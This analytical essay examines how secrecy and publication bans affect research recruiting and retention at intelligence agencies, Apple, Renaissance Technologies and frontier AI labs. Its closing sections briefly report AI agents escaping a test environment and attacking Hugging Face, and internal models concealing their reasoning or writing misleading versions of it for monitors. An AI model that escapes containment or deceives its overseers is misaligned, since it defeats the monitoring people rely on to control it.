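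When GCHQ founded the institute and sought 30 researchers, the head of a British mathematical society thought only about 50 academics would be qualified to join, Times Higher Education reported. More than 100 people have since held fellowships, which suggests that more mathematicians were willing to join than people in the field expected. However, academic posts are scarce, and some fellows may have had no comparable offer. The numbers also don't show whether the best candidates turned GCHQ down.

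### After Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which revealed that the agency had collected Americans' phone and email records on a huge scale. Mathematicians were angrier about signs in the documents that NSA had written a flawed method for generating random numbers and worked to have it adopted as a government standard. Secure communication depends on numbers that outsiders cannot predict, and anyone who knew the flaw could potentially predict the numbers this method produced and read the messages.

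Some mathematicians wanted to break with the agency. Alexander Beilinson of the University of Chicago argued that the American Mathematical Society should cut its ties completely. David Vogan, the society's president, compared the tampering to falsifying medical research for profit. But Richard George, who had worked at NSA for 41 years, wrote that his colleagues would never dream of violating citizens' rights. When Vogan raised the matter with a governing committee in 2014, he found little interest even in a public statement, and he thought most ordinary members felt the same way. The society took no action.

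Money may explain part of this silence. Phillip Rogaway, a computer scientist who refuses NSA funding, complained that most of his colleagues did not object to any source of funding. But NSA's grants program for mathematics was worth about $4 million in 2015, or 1% of what mathematicians received from other federal agencies, and it mattered mainly in a few areas such as number theory. Most mathematicians had little NSA money to lose and still did not object, so many probably did not mind the agency much.

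Recruiting became harder, at least for a time. In November 2014 NSA's director, Michael Rogers, told students at Stanford that his biggest challenge was "getting people in the door in this environment". When one asked what the agency could offer researchers disillusioned with the government, Rogers mentioned serving the nation and the chance to do "neat stuff that you can't legally do anywhere else". The student and the mathematicians who debated working with the agency objected to what it did with their work, not to a lack of permission to publish.

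Later figures on departures do not show a rush to leave after Snowden either. In 2015, two years after the disclosures, 3.3% of NSA staff left, according to a 2017 Reuters report carried by VOA. By early 2017 the rate was just under 6%. In a workforce of 36,000, that is a rise from about 1,200 departures a year to about 2,100. The rate had been climbing since 2009, before the disclosures, as the economy recovered from recession.

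Some technical groups lost people faster than the agency as a whole. *NSA is losing talent over low pay, flagging morale and reorganization* (2018), a *Washington Post* investigation reprinted in the Virginia Gazette, found that NSA had lost several hundred hackers, engineers and data scientists since 2015. Specialists in science, technology and mathematics left at a rate of 5.6% a year, close to the earlier figure for all staff, but hackers and staff at the centre that watches for cyberattacks left at 8% or 9%. These rates were low for the technology industry, and NSA was filling its vacancies, but the new people had less experience. One former official said that some groups had lost almost half their staff, which slowed or ended projects.

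Former NSA employees blamed departures on a disruptive reorganisation, promotion by seniority and low pay, at a time when private cybersecurity jobs could pay $200,000 or more. Several also blamed internal secrecy, because after a series of leaks, new limits on access to data made their work harder and the search for leakers bred suspicion among colleagues. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *NSA Morale* (2018) that the theft and release of NSA's hacking tools by a group called the Shadow Brokers had hurt morale much more than Snowden had. Nobody in these accounts cites the ban on publishing as a reason for leaving. NSA responded with higher pay, more promotions and more choice of where to work.

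### How open research caught up

The agencies had a near monopoly on advanced cryptography when Diffie and Hellman began working on it. Colleagues warned the two men against entering a field the government dominated, according to an interview in Communications of the ACM. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler predicted in the NSA's classified journal that the agency's technical advantage would "certainly be eroded" as outsiders discovered and shared ideas.

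NSA could forbid its own staff to publish, but had little power over anyone else. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that cryptography was a weapons technology and that publishing research on it might break export law. Many academics took this as a threat to their freedom to publish, and the letter drew national press coverage. Four years later a study group of the American Council on Education recommended voluntary prepublication review, in which authors would send papers to NSA before printing them.

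Gregory Breit had stopped the publication of American fission papers with a similar voluntary scheme in 1940, when physicists feared a German bomb. In 1981 the United States was at peace, businesses wanted good encryption, and the main papers on public-key cryptography had been in print for years.

NSA kept its lead in some areas. In a 2014 report, the government's standards institute said it had deferred to NSA on the flawed number generator because of the agency's "vastly superior expertise" in elliptic curves, the branch of mathematics involved. But Microsoft's security experts pointed out the possible flaw in 2007, a year after the institute approved the standard. NSA's specialists may still have known more than anyone outside the agency, but there were now enough outside experts to check their work.

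GCHQ's failure to exploit its own discovery is also weak evidence that it lacked talent. Cocks says that the agency studied his method seriously and correctly judged it too expensive, because computers of the time would have needed special hardware and would still have been slow. Campbell gives more weight to the researchers' isolation. In his 1976 paper, Williamson admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" and wanted help from someone who knew more number theory. GCHQ had hired the people who made the discovery but could not let them consult everyone who might have tested it, whereas an academic could have asked any expert in the world.

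Secrecy also kept public-key cryptography from other parts of the Western defence establishment. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms control treaties first learned of digital signatures, one use of the technique, from *Scientific American* and started work on them at once.

Open research can overtake a secret agency even if the agency hires everyone it wants. Suppose an agency employs 100 good cryptographers and universities employ 10. If the universities later employ 1,000, the agency will probably lose its lead even if nobody resigns. Attributing that loss to researchers' preference for open publication would require evidence that many of the 1,000 would have joined the agency if it had let them publish. Neither the recruiting record nor the departures provide that evidence.

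Falling behind also hurts a secret agency less than it would hurt an open rival, because its staff can read everything outsiders publish and give nothing back. But they need time to read it. Cocks could not keep up with the relevant theory, and he learned of RSA from *Scientific American*. He pushed for the Heilbronn Institute partly to address this problem. GCHQ pays for half of a mathematician's time and leaves the other half for open research, so it gets people who still follow current work.

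## Apple and the trading firms

Most companies that keep research secret cannot appeal to national security as NSA and GCHQ do, so they have to offer something else that other employers do not. Apple kept its AI results and methods secret until December 2016, when it began letting researchers publish because it wanted to hire and keep more of them. Renaissance Technologies, an American hedge fund, has hidden its trading methods since 1982, but it still recruited accomplished scientists, and few of them left for other firms.

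### Apple's trouble with AI researchers

In October 2015 Jack Clark of Bloomberg reported that Apple's reluctance to publish was limiting its AI work and its hiring, according to The Mac Observer's *Bloomberg Suggests Apple's Secrecy Hurting AI Software Development*. Apple had published no AI papers, while Google's researchers published regularly. AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says* adds that Apple's AI staff had to lock their offices when they left and did not know what similar teams in the company were doing.

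Most of the evidence that Apple's secrecy hurt hiring was the opinion of professors. MacRumors' *Apple's Culture of Secrecy Slowing its Artificial Intelligence Development* (2015) quotes Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal as saying that the strongest people avoid "a closed environment where it's all secret". *Apple's Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development*, a 2015 post by the blogger pbokelly, quotes a passage in which Trevor Darrell of Berkeley worried that secrecy would also put off promising graduate students. Both professors trained the people Apple wanted, so they probably knew what their students thought, but they didn't say how many had turned Apple down, and Apple was still hiring dozens of people at the time.

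Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, said that if you forbid scientists to talk about their work, "you basically ruin their career", according to Business Insider. He was competing with Apple for staff, which gave him an interest in saying so, but he also required his own researchers to publish.

Secrecy also made Apple's machine-learning program look weak. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), an interview study, reports that researchers often took Apple's lack of papers as a sign that the program had made little progress. Candidates could not inspect its work before joining, so some may have stayed away because they expected weak colleagues, whether or not they wanted to publish.

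The best evidence that secrecy hurt Apple's hiring is that the company began letting its AI researchers publish. In October 2016 it hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon University as director of AI research. That December he showed a slide at a conference in Barcelona that read "Can we publish? Yes", according to domain-b's *Apple to start publishing its AI research* (2016). Apple's first AI paper appeared within weeks. Salakhutdinov said the aim was to attract and keep leading AI researchers, SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reported. Apple valued secrecy highly, so it is unlikely to have relaxed it for a problem it considered minor.

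### What permission to publish achieved

In July 2017 Apple launched the *Apple Machine Learning Journal*, a website for its research. According to Fortune (2017), the first entry was a rewritten version of an earlier paper with the researchers' names removed. An unsigned article could advertise Apple, but it didn't give its writers credit for being first or a reputation they could take to another employer.

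A year after Apple announced in Barcelona that its researchers could publish, BuzzFeed News found that the journal had seven entries, all credited to teams. BuzzFeed found only four papers by Apple researchers on the main preprint server, one of which had won a best-paper award at a leading computer vision conference. By their own counts, Facebook had published 125 AI papers in 2016, Google 203 and Microsoft 847.

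Some candidates were still wary. Apple had tried to recruit Yuhuai Wu, a former student of Salakhutdinov, but Wu wondered whether he would remain visible to other researchers if he joined and whether he could do the research he wanted. Another researcher said Apple had refused to give a friend of his even a vague idea of what the job would involve.

Apple's secrecy went well beyond a ban on papers. A former engineer told BuzzFeed News that in a team of ten, five people might know about a project while the other five did not. He said this caused bad feeling because people could not see the purpose of their work. Scientists at Los Alamos had also opposed this kind of compartmentalisation. Researchers who disliked it might have turned Apple down even if they could publish freely, so Apple's hiring trouble before 2016 probably overstates the effect of the publication ban alone.

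Nine years after the change of policy, Apple was losing AI researchers anyway. At least four left within a few weeks, along with a senior executive from the Siri team, according to MacDailyNews' *Latest blow to Apple* (2026). Permission to publish was not enough to keep them, though more might have left under a ban. Publishing rights only remove an objection to an employer and cannot make up for a rival's better computers or more exciting projects, or for the enormous pay that AI companies had begun to offer the most sought-after researchers.

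### How Renaissance recruited scientists

Jim Simons, who founded Renaissance, had won a major prize in geometry and broken codes at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does secret work for the American government. He lost that job after publicly denouncing the Vietnam War. Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* reports that when he needed help finding patterns in prices, he turned to two former colleagues from the institute, Elwyn Berlekamp and Leonard Baum, and to two mathematicians from Stony Brook University. The former codebreakers were used to working without public credit and knew how to look for faint signals in noisy data.

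In 1993 Renaissance hired Nick Patterson, who had broken codes for both British and American intelligence. He then approached two acquaintances at IBM, Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, pioneers of computer translation and speech recognition. They joined for a 50% raise, more than the 31% that Stern's best-known estimate implies for giving up publication. But Renaissance was also asking them to change fields, and Patterson recalled that IBM was in serious trouble and morale there was poor. Several of their IBM colleagues followed, including twin brothers who had trained as string theorists. Moving as a group probably made the change easier, as at Los Alamos.

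Simons avoided people with a background in finance. "We hire people who have done good science," he once said. He judged them by their open work, which had also earned many of them a scientific reputation before they arrived. Another paper would have done less for the reputation of Brown or Mercer than for that of a graduate student like Wu. Simons's researchers could also return to open research in another subject. Berlekamp went back to academic life in 1991, and Patterson later took up genetics.

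The work did not have to be scientifically novel. A former Renaissance researcher, quoted in Sileret's *Renaissance Technologies*, recalled that the firm's most important statistical tool was simple regression, which fits a straight line to data on two quantities. He said a reasonably bright high-school student could do it. Renaissance had string theorists from Harvard doing it, and he thought the firm was right to hire them. They probably joined more for the pay and colleagues than for the mathematics.

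### Profits that depend on secrecy

Renaissance makes most of its money through the Medallion Fund, which is open to its roughly 300 employees and a few people close to the firm. The host of an interview published by the exchange operator ICE put the fund's trading gains since 1988 at more than $100 billion and its average annual return at 66%.

These profits depend on secrecy because a trading discovery loses its value once others use it. One Renaissance scientist noticed that related options and futures stopped trading 15 minutes apart, and the firm made money from the gap for a time. If he had published the finding, other traders would have traded on it until the opportunity disappeared. Brown revealed at a 2013 conference that French shares were slightly less likely to rise when Paris was cloudy, but that signal had never made much money.

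Renaissance gives its staff a share of the profits that its secrecy protects. Each employee may buy shares in the Medallion fund, and those who contribute more to the firm, including by collaborating, may buy more. The firm also holds back a quarter of each person's pay and invests it in the fund for four years.

An employee with $1 million in the fund would earn $400,000 a year if it returned 40% after fees, roughly what Bloomberg reported for the years up to 2016. If a colleague published a method and rivals' trading halved the return, the employee would earn $200,000 a year less, as would everyone else with $1 million invested. Renaissance's staff therefore had a personal reason to support the publication ban. An Apple researcher had much less to gain from keeping quiet about face recognition, because Apple's profits came mainly from selling devices.

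As the most profitable company in the world, Apple could easily have paid more, but Google and Facebook were also rich and offered similar research with permission to publish. Renaissance's direct competitors, by contrast, had the same reason it did to hide their best signals. Scientists who wanted to publish could stay at a university, but could not expect to find another trading firm that would pay as well and let them publish.

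A covert AI program could copy Renaissance only if its secret work earned money. A company might use a hidden model to trade, for example, and share the profits with the researchers who built it. A government laboratory whose model never earned anything would have to pay its researchers from its budget.

### Open inside, closed outside

Renaissance hid its methods from outsiders but shared them freely among its researchers. "We make sure everyone knows what everyone else is doing," Simons said in 2010. Teams had their own areas, but in practice anyone could work on anything, and everyone met on Tuesdays to discuss ideas. The MIT finance professor Andrew Lo called the firm "the commercial version of the Manhattan Project", and the Tuesday meeting resembled the Los Alamos colloquium. Renaissance's scientists had a small, expert audience for their ideas, which Apple's divided teams lacked.

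Renaissance also made leaving difficult. The blogger Mukherjee, drawing on an episode of the podcast *Acquired*, describes a lifetime non-disclosure agreement, bonuses paid out over several years, and a non-compete agreement that barred staff from joining a competitor for a long period after they left. This account is second-hand and does not establish the exact terms. The podcast's hosts also thought the firm's location in a small Long Island town helped, because staff seldom met anyone else in finance.

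Despite these measures, two researchers, Alexander Belopolsky and Pavel Volfbeyn, announced in 2003 that they were leaving Renaissance for a rival, Millennium Partners, which had offered them healthy bonuses and a large share of the profits they made. Renaissance sued them and Millennium because it feared they would take its secrets, and the parties later settled. The two men were moving from one secretive firm to another for better terms, so the dispute had nothing to do with publishing. According to Mukherjee, Renaissance lost no meaningful advantage.

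Departures like these were rare. Bloomberg found that hardly anyone left Renaissance except to go into academia or philanthropy. Some of those who returned to universities may have missed publishing, but too few left to harm the firm.

### Competition with AI companies

Trading firms now compete for staff with employers that can match much of their pay and offer more public recognition. *The Million-Dollar Talent Wars for 20-Something Math Geniuses* (Amann, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that elite trading firms were giving new graduates million-dollar pay deals because OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the same people. The usual starting package at the top trading and AI companies was lower, at $350,000 to $500,000, according to *월가·실리콘밸리 '수학천재' 영입전…신입 연봉 100만달러 시대* (김, 2026), a Korean summary of that article. A million dollars for the right graduate is a small expense for a trading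 firm like Jane Street, which made a profit of $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. One star employee's algorithm can earn a firm hundreds of millions of dollars.

These young recruits have had little time to build an academic reputation, and they still accept secret work, so high pay often seems to be enough to attract them without one.

Non-compete agreements give trading firms little protection against AI companies, because they only stop staff from joining competitors, and AI companies don't compete with them in trading. According to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), lawsuits over such moves are also unlikely, and California, where most big AI companies are based, largely prohibits non-competes. Someone who does have to wait can do visible work in the meantime. One researcher who left the hedge fund Two Sigma spent his non-compete period on side projects,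 including a program that wrote captions for *New Yorker* cartoons, according to Hedgeweek.

Two people who moved from Jane Street to Anthropic in 2025 said they were drawn by the excitement of being part of the next big thing. One of them, Charles Guo, thought that AI would change the world and that it was important to be involved. Neither reason depends on publishing papers, and both could help a covert AI program recruit.

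Trading firms have nevertheless begun to pay for open research. Qube Research & Technologies sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and G-Research supports 43 doctoral students at eight British universities, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war*. Some of this money comes with "complete academic freedom" and no expectation that the work will be useful in finance. Davies suggests in *Morning Coffee*, a column on financial careers, that the firms want students to see their staff at academic conferences and conclude that a trader can still belong to the research community. The firms can fund this work without revealing their trading methods, because the students do not need access to them. Like GCHQ with the Heilbronn Institute, they are paying for some open mathematics to make jobs in secret mathematics more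 attractive.

Researchers have moved both ways between AI companies and trading firms. Hudson River Trading has lost several employees to OpenAI, and people from Two Sigma have joined Anthropic, while former Google DeepMind scientists have gone to Jump Trading and Citadel Securities. In June 2026, Hudson River's head of AI, Iain Dunning, said the AI companies had become less of a threat because rapid growth had changed their culture and they had "become big tech" (McMurray, *A junior partner at electronic trading firm G-Research left*). Dunning recruits for a competitor and may have been optimistic, but the scientists who left DeepMind for trading firms evidently did not consider public recognition essential.

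## Frontier AI companies that publish less

Scientists who joined Renaissance knew beforehand that they would not publish their work there. Many researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta joined laboratories that published freely, and the companies tightened the rules afterwards. How these researchers responded is useful evidence of how much they valued publishing, although their pay, projects and managers also changed in those years.

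### How the companies became more secretive

In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, a design for AI models that any competitor could copy. It became a fundamental component of OpenAI's models, as Márquez notes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, and in 2023 it also withheld GPT-4's training method. Google saw OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 as a threat to its search business, and in 2023 it merged its two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, Google put product development ahead of research after the merger and gave teams working on its Gemini models more resources than research teams.

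Meta stayed open for longer. LeCun had required researchers at its Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) to publish. The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reported that in the autumn of 2025 Meta introduced an additional review before FAIR could publish. The company wanted FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Some members saw the change as a new limit on their freedom, but a Meta spokesperson quoted in heise's *FAIR* said, "we have not prevented researchers from publishing."

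Anthropic decides what to publish by subject. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who joined the company in 2025, understood that it published safety research but not its work on training models and designing products. Carlini (2025) explains in *Career Update* that Anthropic did not regard this training and product work as research.

All these companies hide methods and hold back some results, but none of them hides its existence.

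### DeepMind's rules of April 2025

On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises the report, researchers now needed several approvals, and strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months.

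DeepMind blocked other papers completely, including, according to ITdaily, papers that contained sensitive information about Gemini or compared it unfavourably with competitors. DeepMind also sometimes stopped researchers from publishing flaws they had found in other companies' systems, because it did not want to appear hostile.

Researchers might object more strongly to suppressing an unflattering comparison than to keeping a training method secret. Most company researchers probably expect secrecy that protects an investment, but they may consider it dishonest to hide a result to protect the company's image, an objection that extra pay would not remove.

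Six months is much less than Seaborg or Cocks had to wait. But several companies work on the same problems as DeepMind, and one of them could publish the same result during those months. The DeepMind researcher would then lose priority, even though the company eventually released the paper.

One researcher told the *Financial Times* that a publication ban was "a career killer". Another complained that DeepMind now cared more about products and less about research for the public good. ITdaily reports that the restrictions directly led some people to leave. DeepMind acknowledged its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research. Accounts from seven people are enough to show that the rules caused resentment, but not how many of their colleagues left because of the rules.

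### The Zeki data

Later figures suggest that DeepMind's position in the labour market weakened considerably. Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the movement of skilled workers, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. The data, compiled in August 2026, exclude managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. Nolan (2026) reported the results in the *Fortune* article *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

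In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people in these roles for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about two to one. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of all such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share had dropped to 18.6%. Zeki found no steeper fall for any major AI laboratory in any region.

| Company | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Share of people leaving DeepMind who went there |
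|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | n/a |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not given | 21% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 14% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 25% |

The number of hires per departure depends on how fast a company grows as well as on how many people want to leave. Suppose two laboratories each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 a year, so their staff are equally likely to leave. If the first doubles in size that year, it must hire 1,100 people, or 11 for each departure. If the second grows by 10%, it must hire only 200, or two for each departure. Anthropic has grown much faster than DeepMind, which must account for part of the difference between 22 and 2.

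The regional figures also exaggerate DeepMind's decline, because its competitors were expanding. Suppose AI companies hired 1,000 people in the region in 2022–23, including 490 at DeepMind. If hiring then grew by 23% a year, the rate Zeki found for the whole sector, the companies would have hired about 1,860 people in 2025–26. DeepMind's 18.6% share would be about 346 people, so its hiring would have fallen by 29% while its share fell by 62%.

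DeepMind was still growing but had more trouble attracting and keeping people than three years earlier. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

### Whether the rules caused the departures

The dates provide little support for this explanation. Nolan gives hires per departure only for the start and end of a period of more than three years, so a reader cannot tell whether the ratio began to fall before or after April 2025. The period also began soon after ChatGPT's launch and in the year of the merger with Google Brain, which changed the laboratory's work as well as its publication policy.

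Contracts could also have delayed any effect of the rules. In Britain, where it is based, DeepMind could use noncompete clauses to keep some departing employees from joining a competitor for months, and some senior researchers had to spend a year on paid leave. Such clauses are a mild form of exit control. Someone who resigned over the April 2025 rules might not have joined another company until spring 2026. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) quotes a former employee who called a year "forever in AI". Google said that its contracts followed market standards and that it used the clauses selectively.

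The publication rules were probably not the main reason people left DeepMind, because most did not go to employers with clearly looser rules. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, none of which is clearly more open about its strongest models. Anthropic does not publish how it trains them. Meta tightened its own publication review a few months after DeepMind did. OpenAI released an open model in August 2025, *Fortune* reported, but it has kept the training of its main models secret for years.

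Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that until at least 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published about their models, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, although it reviewed and approved reports by new ones. OpenAI said it usually removed secret details but did not want to approve whole reports.

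A count of papers per researcher at each company would be a better test, because official policies may differ from practice. A safety researcher could also gain some freedom to publish by moving from DeepMind to Anthropic, though someone who trained models would not. And 40% of the leavers went elsewhere, some perhaps to universities or start-ups that let them publish. Given where the leavers went, the publication rules probably did not cause most departures, but they could have caused a sizeable minority.

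The rules most affected research on large language models and on systems that combine text with images or sound. Specialists in these fields made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined. But other AI companies wanted these specialists most, so higher offers could also explain the difference.

### Pay, unlisted shares and product work

Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving for large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft and pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and because of falling morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. They did not cite publication rules as a reason.

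Morale had suffered partly because DeepMind was struggling to finish its products. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model missed three release dates in 2026. One engineer reported working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that people were burning out. The company offered some staff large bonuses and extra shares to stay, but employees said this did not make up for the burnout.

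For other researchers, the work itself had changed. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products for Google. In the year to July 2026, DeepMind moved most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors to other projects, many related to Gemini. AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for it. Of the paper's 29 named authors, 13 have now left DeepMind, including Jumper and two colleagues who went to Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Those who left already had one of the best-known papers in modern science, so another publication would have added little to their reputations. Stern's biologists seemed to value continuing their own research at least as much as permission to publish, and the same may be true of them.

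The largest pay offers make it almost impossible to see the effect of publication rules. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his employees were refusing $100 million offers from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and that he was not matching them, according to a *Fortune* headline. If such an offer were spread over four years, it would pay $25 million a year. A researcher earning $1 million who wanted 31% more to give up publishing, the figure implied by Stern's best-known estimate, would want an extra $310,000 a year. The offer would pay about 80 times that amount.

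The Anthropic employees' refusals suggest that some researchers care about things other than immediate pay. But Amodei had an interest in advertising his employees' loyalty, and they may have expected their Anthropic shares to make them rich anyway. Anthropic also kept its training methods secret, so these employees were probably not staying for the freedom to publish them.

Meta had to pay to keep people as well. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta’s self-inflicted resignation-wave* reports that the company began offering large share grants to engineers who had resigned to join Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. Many of them had wanted to leave after layoffs and forced transfers. Meta had lost researchers even while FAIR was publishing freely. More than half of the researchers who wrote the paper on Llama, Meta's first major language model, left within months of publishing it, according to Fortune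 (2025). The paper may have helped competitors find them.

### Researchers who did move for freedom to publish

Carlini is the clearest example of someone who left DeepMind because of its publication rules. He studied security flaws in AI models and joined Google Brain in 2018, when he considered it by far the best place for open research. In March 2025, a few weeks before the *Financial Times* report, he announced that he was leaving because getting papers approved had become too difficult. To outsiders he had seemed to be publishing normally, but he had managed this only by forcing his papers through "regardless of what the rules say".

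He believed that research on the security of AI models should be open by default, and that scientific papers should not be promotional like press releases or hedged like legal documents. He also admitted that he was privileged to be able to leave a very good job over what he called a mild annoyance. Most researchers are less free to leave a job for that reason.

Even so, Carlini passed over more open options and joined Anthropic for a year because he thought he could have the most influence at a company that trained large models. He considered a university post only briefly and turned down the chance to start a non-profit, though he had several potential funders. Before accepting, he spent more than twenty hours talking to Anthropic's staff, from founders to junior researchers, and received assurances about his work that he thought others might not get.

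A secretive company can therefore recruit someone like Carlini by letting him publish on one subject, and his papers don't have to reveal how the company trains its models. This would be harder for a program that hides its existence, because anyone who publishes needs a plausible employer.

LeCun went further and founded a laboratory that publishes. The additional review at FAIR bothered him so much that in September 2025 he talked to colleagues about resigning as its chief scientist. But he was also unhappy that Meta had made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratories, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. He thought large language models were a dead end, but Meta was spending billions on them. He also disliked reporting to Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old executive whom he called inexperienced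 in research. The Decoder quoted him as saying, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do."

His company, AMI Labs, publishes research and contributes free software tools while developing products to license. Built In reports that the company was trying to raise $500 million at its launch, so investors were evidently willing to consider a laboratory that published. However, AMI builds models that learn how the physical world works and does not aim to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, so a researcher who wants to train the strongest language models gains little from its openness.

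Other well-known researchers, including David Silver, have left DeepMind to start companies. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion from its first investors. Hurd told Nolan that research-minded people were leaving to set up their own companies and taking friends with them. These founders can choose their own research problems, but investors who have invested that much may want to keep the methods secret.

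### What researchers used their leverage for

Top researchers were scarce in 2026, which gave them considerable influence over their employers. They campaigned publicly mainly on safety, regulation and military work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised, Curi reports. Employees say they also helped persuade the company to work with lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent audit bill in California. A spokesperson attributed the company's positions mainly to how fast the technology was advancing, and executives were also responding to growing public hostility towards AI.

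Google's researchers had less success. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Google to reconsider. In May some DeepMind staff in London began the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory, but Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, resigned in June and said months of argument inside the company had achieved nothing.

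More than 1,000 employees across the industry signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) reports that 394 of them worked at OpenAI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked the race to build more powerful models. Several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

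None of these campaigns demanded looser rules on publishing papers. Researchers at DeepMind and FAIR complained to journalists about the rules, but there is no sign that hundreds of them signed a letter about it. Some may have negotiated their own exemptions, as Carlini did at Anthropic, which would leave no public trace. Others may have thought secrecy about methods was justified, particularly if they feared publishing would speed up the race.

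Many of them could also speak publicly without writing papers, because AI companies let researchers boast about their successes, criticise competitors and argue about AI on the social network X. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 X post in which Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but "very happy" that he could say so. Being able to speak publicly gives researchers some of the recognition that papers would have given them, and a covert program that hides its existence could not offer that freedom.

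### The dismissals at OpenAI

Less than three weeks after that post, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

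OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. The Straits Times reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside evaluator. But OpenAI's later statement to *Fortune* did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

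The three researchers dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and which she says she had asked IT to remove. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. They say he removed sensitive details before sharing material and believed that senior managers supported the work. They also deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and say the leak damaged their own efforts.

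Without OpenAI's evidence, nobody outside the company can judge whether the dismissals were justified. The dismissals showed other employees that being hard to replace would not necessarily protect them. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to give outside auditors continued access and set clear rules for working with them. They also wanted researchers to be able to discuss risks with outside experts, though they did not ask for more freedom to publish papers. Strict secrecy would prevent both publication and these discussions.

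### Models kept inside the companies

People still talked to the press after the dismissals. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

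The sources said the most advanced models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models concealed their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher feared that models smarter than their developers would succeed in tricking them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

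An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases.

Keeping the strongest models internal would make it harder for researchers to show outsiders what they had built. Mills does not report anyone objecting to the loss of public credit. The sources revealed the gap between internal and public models out of concern about safety, so a covert program could face similar leaks even if its staff had no wish to publish.

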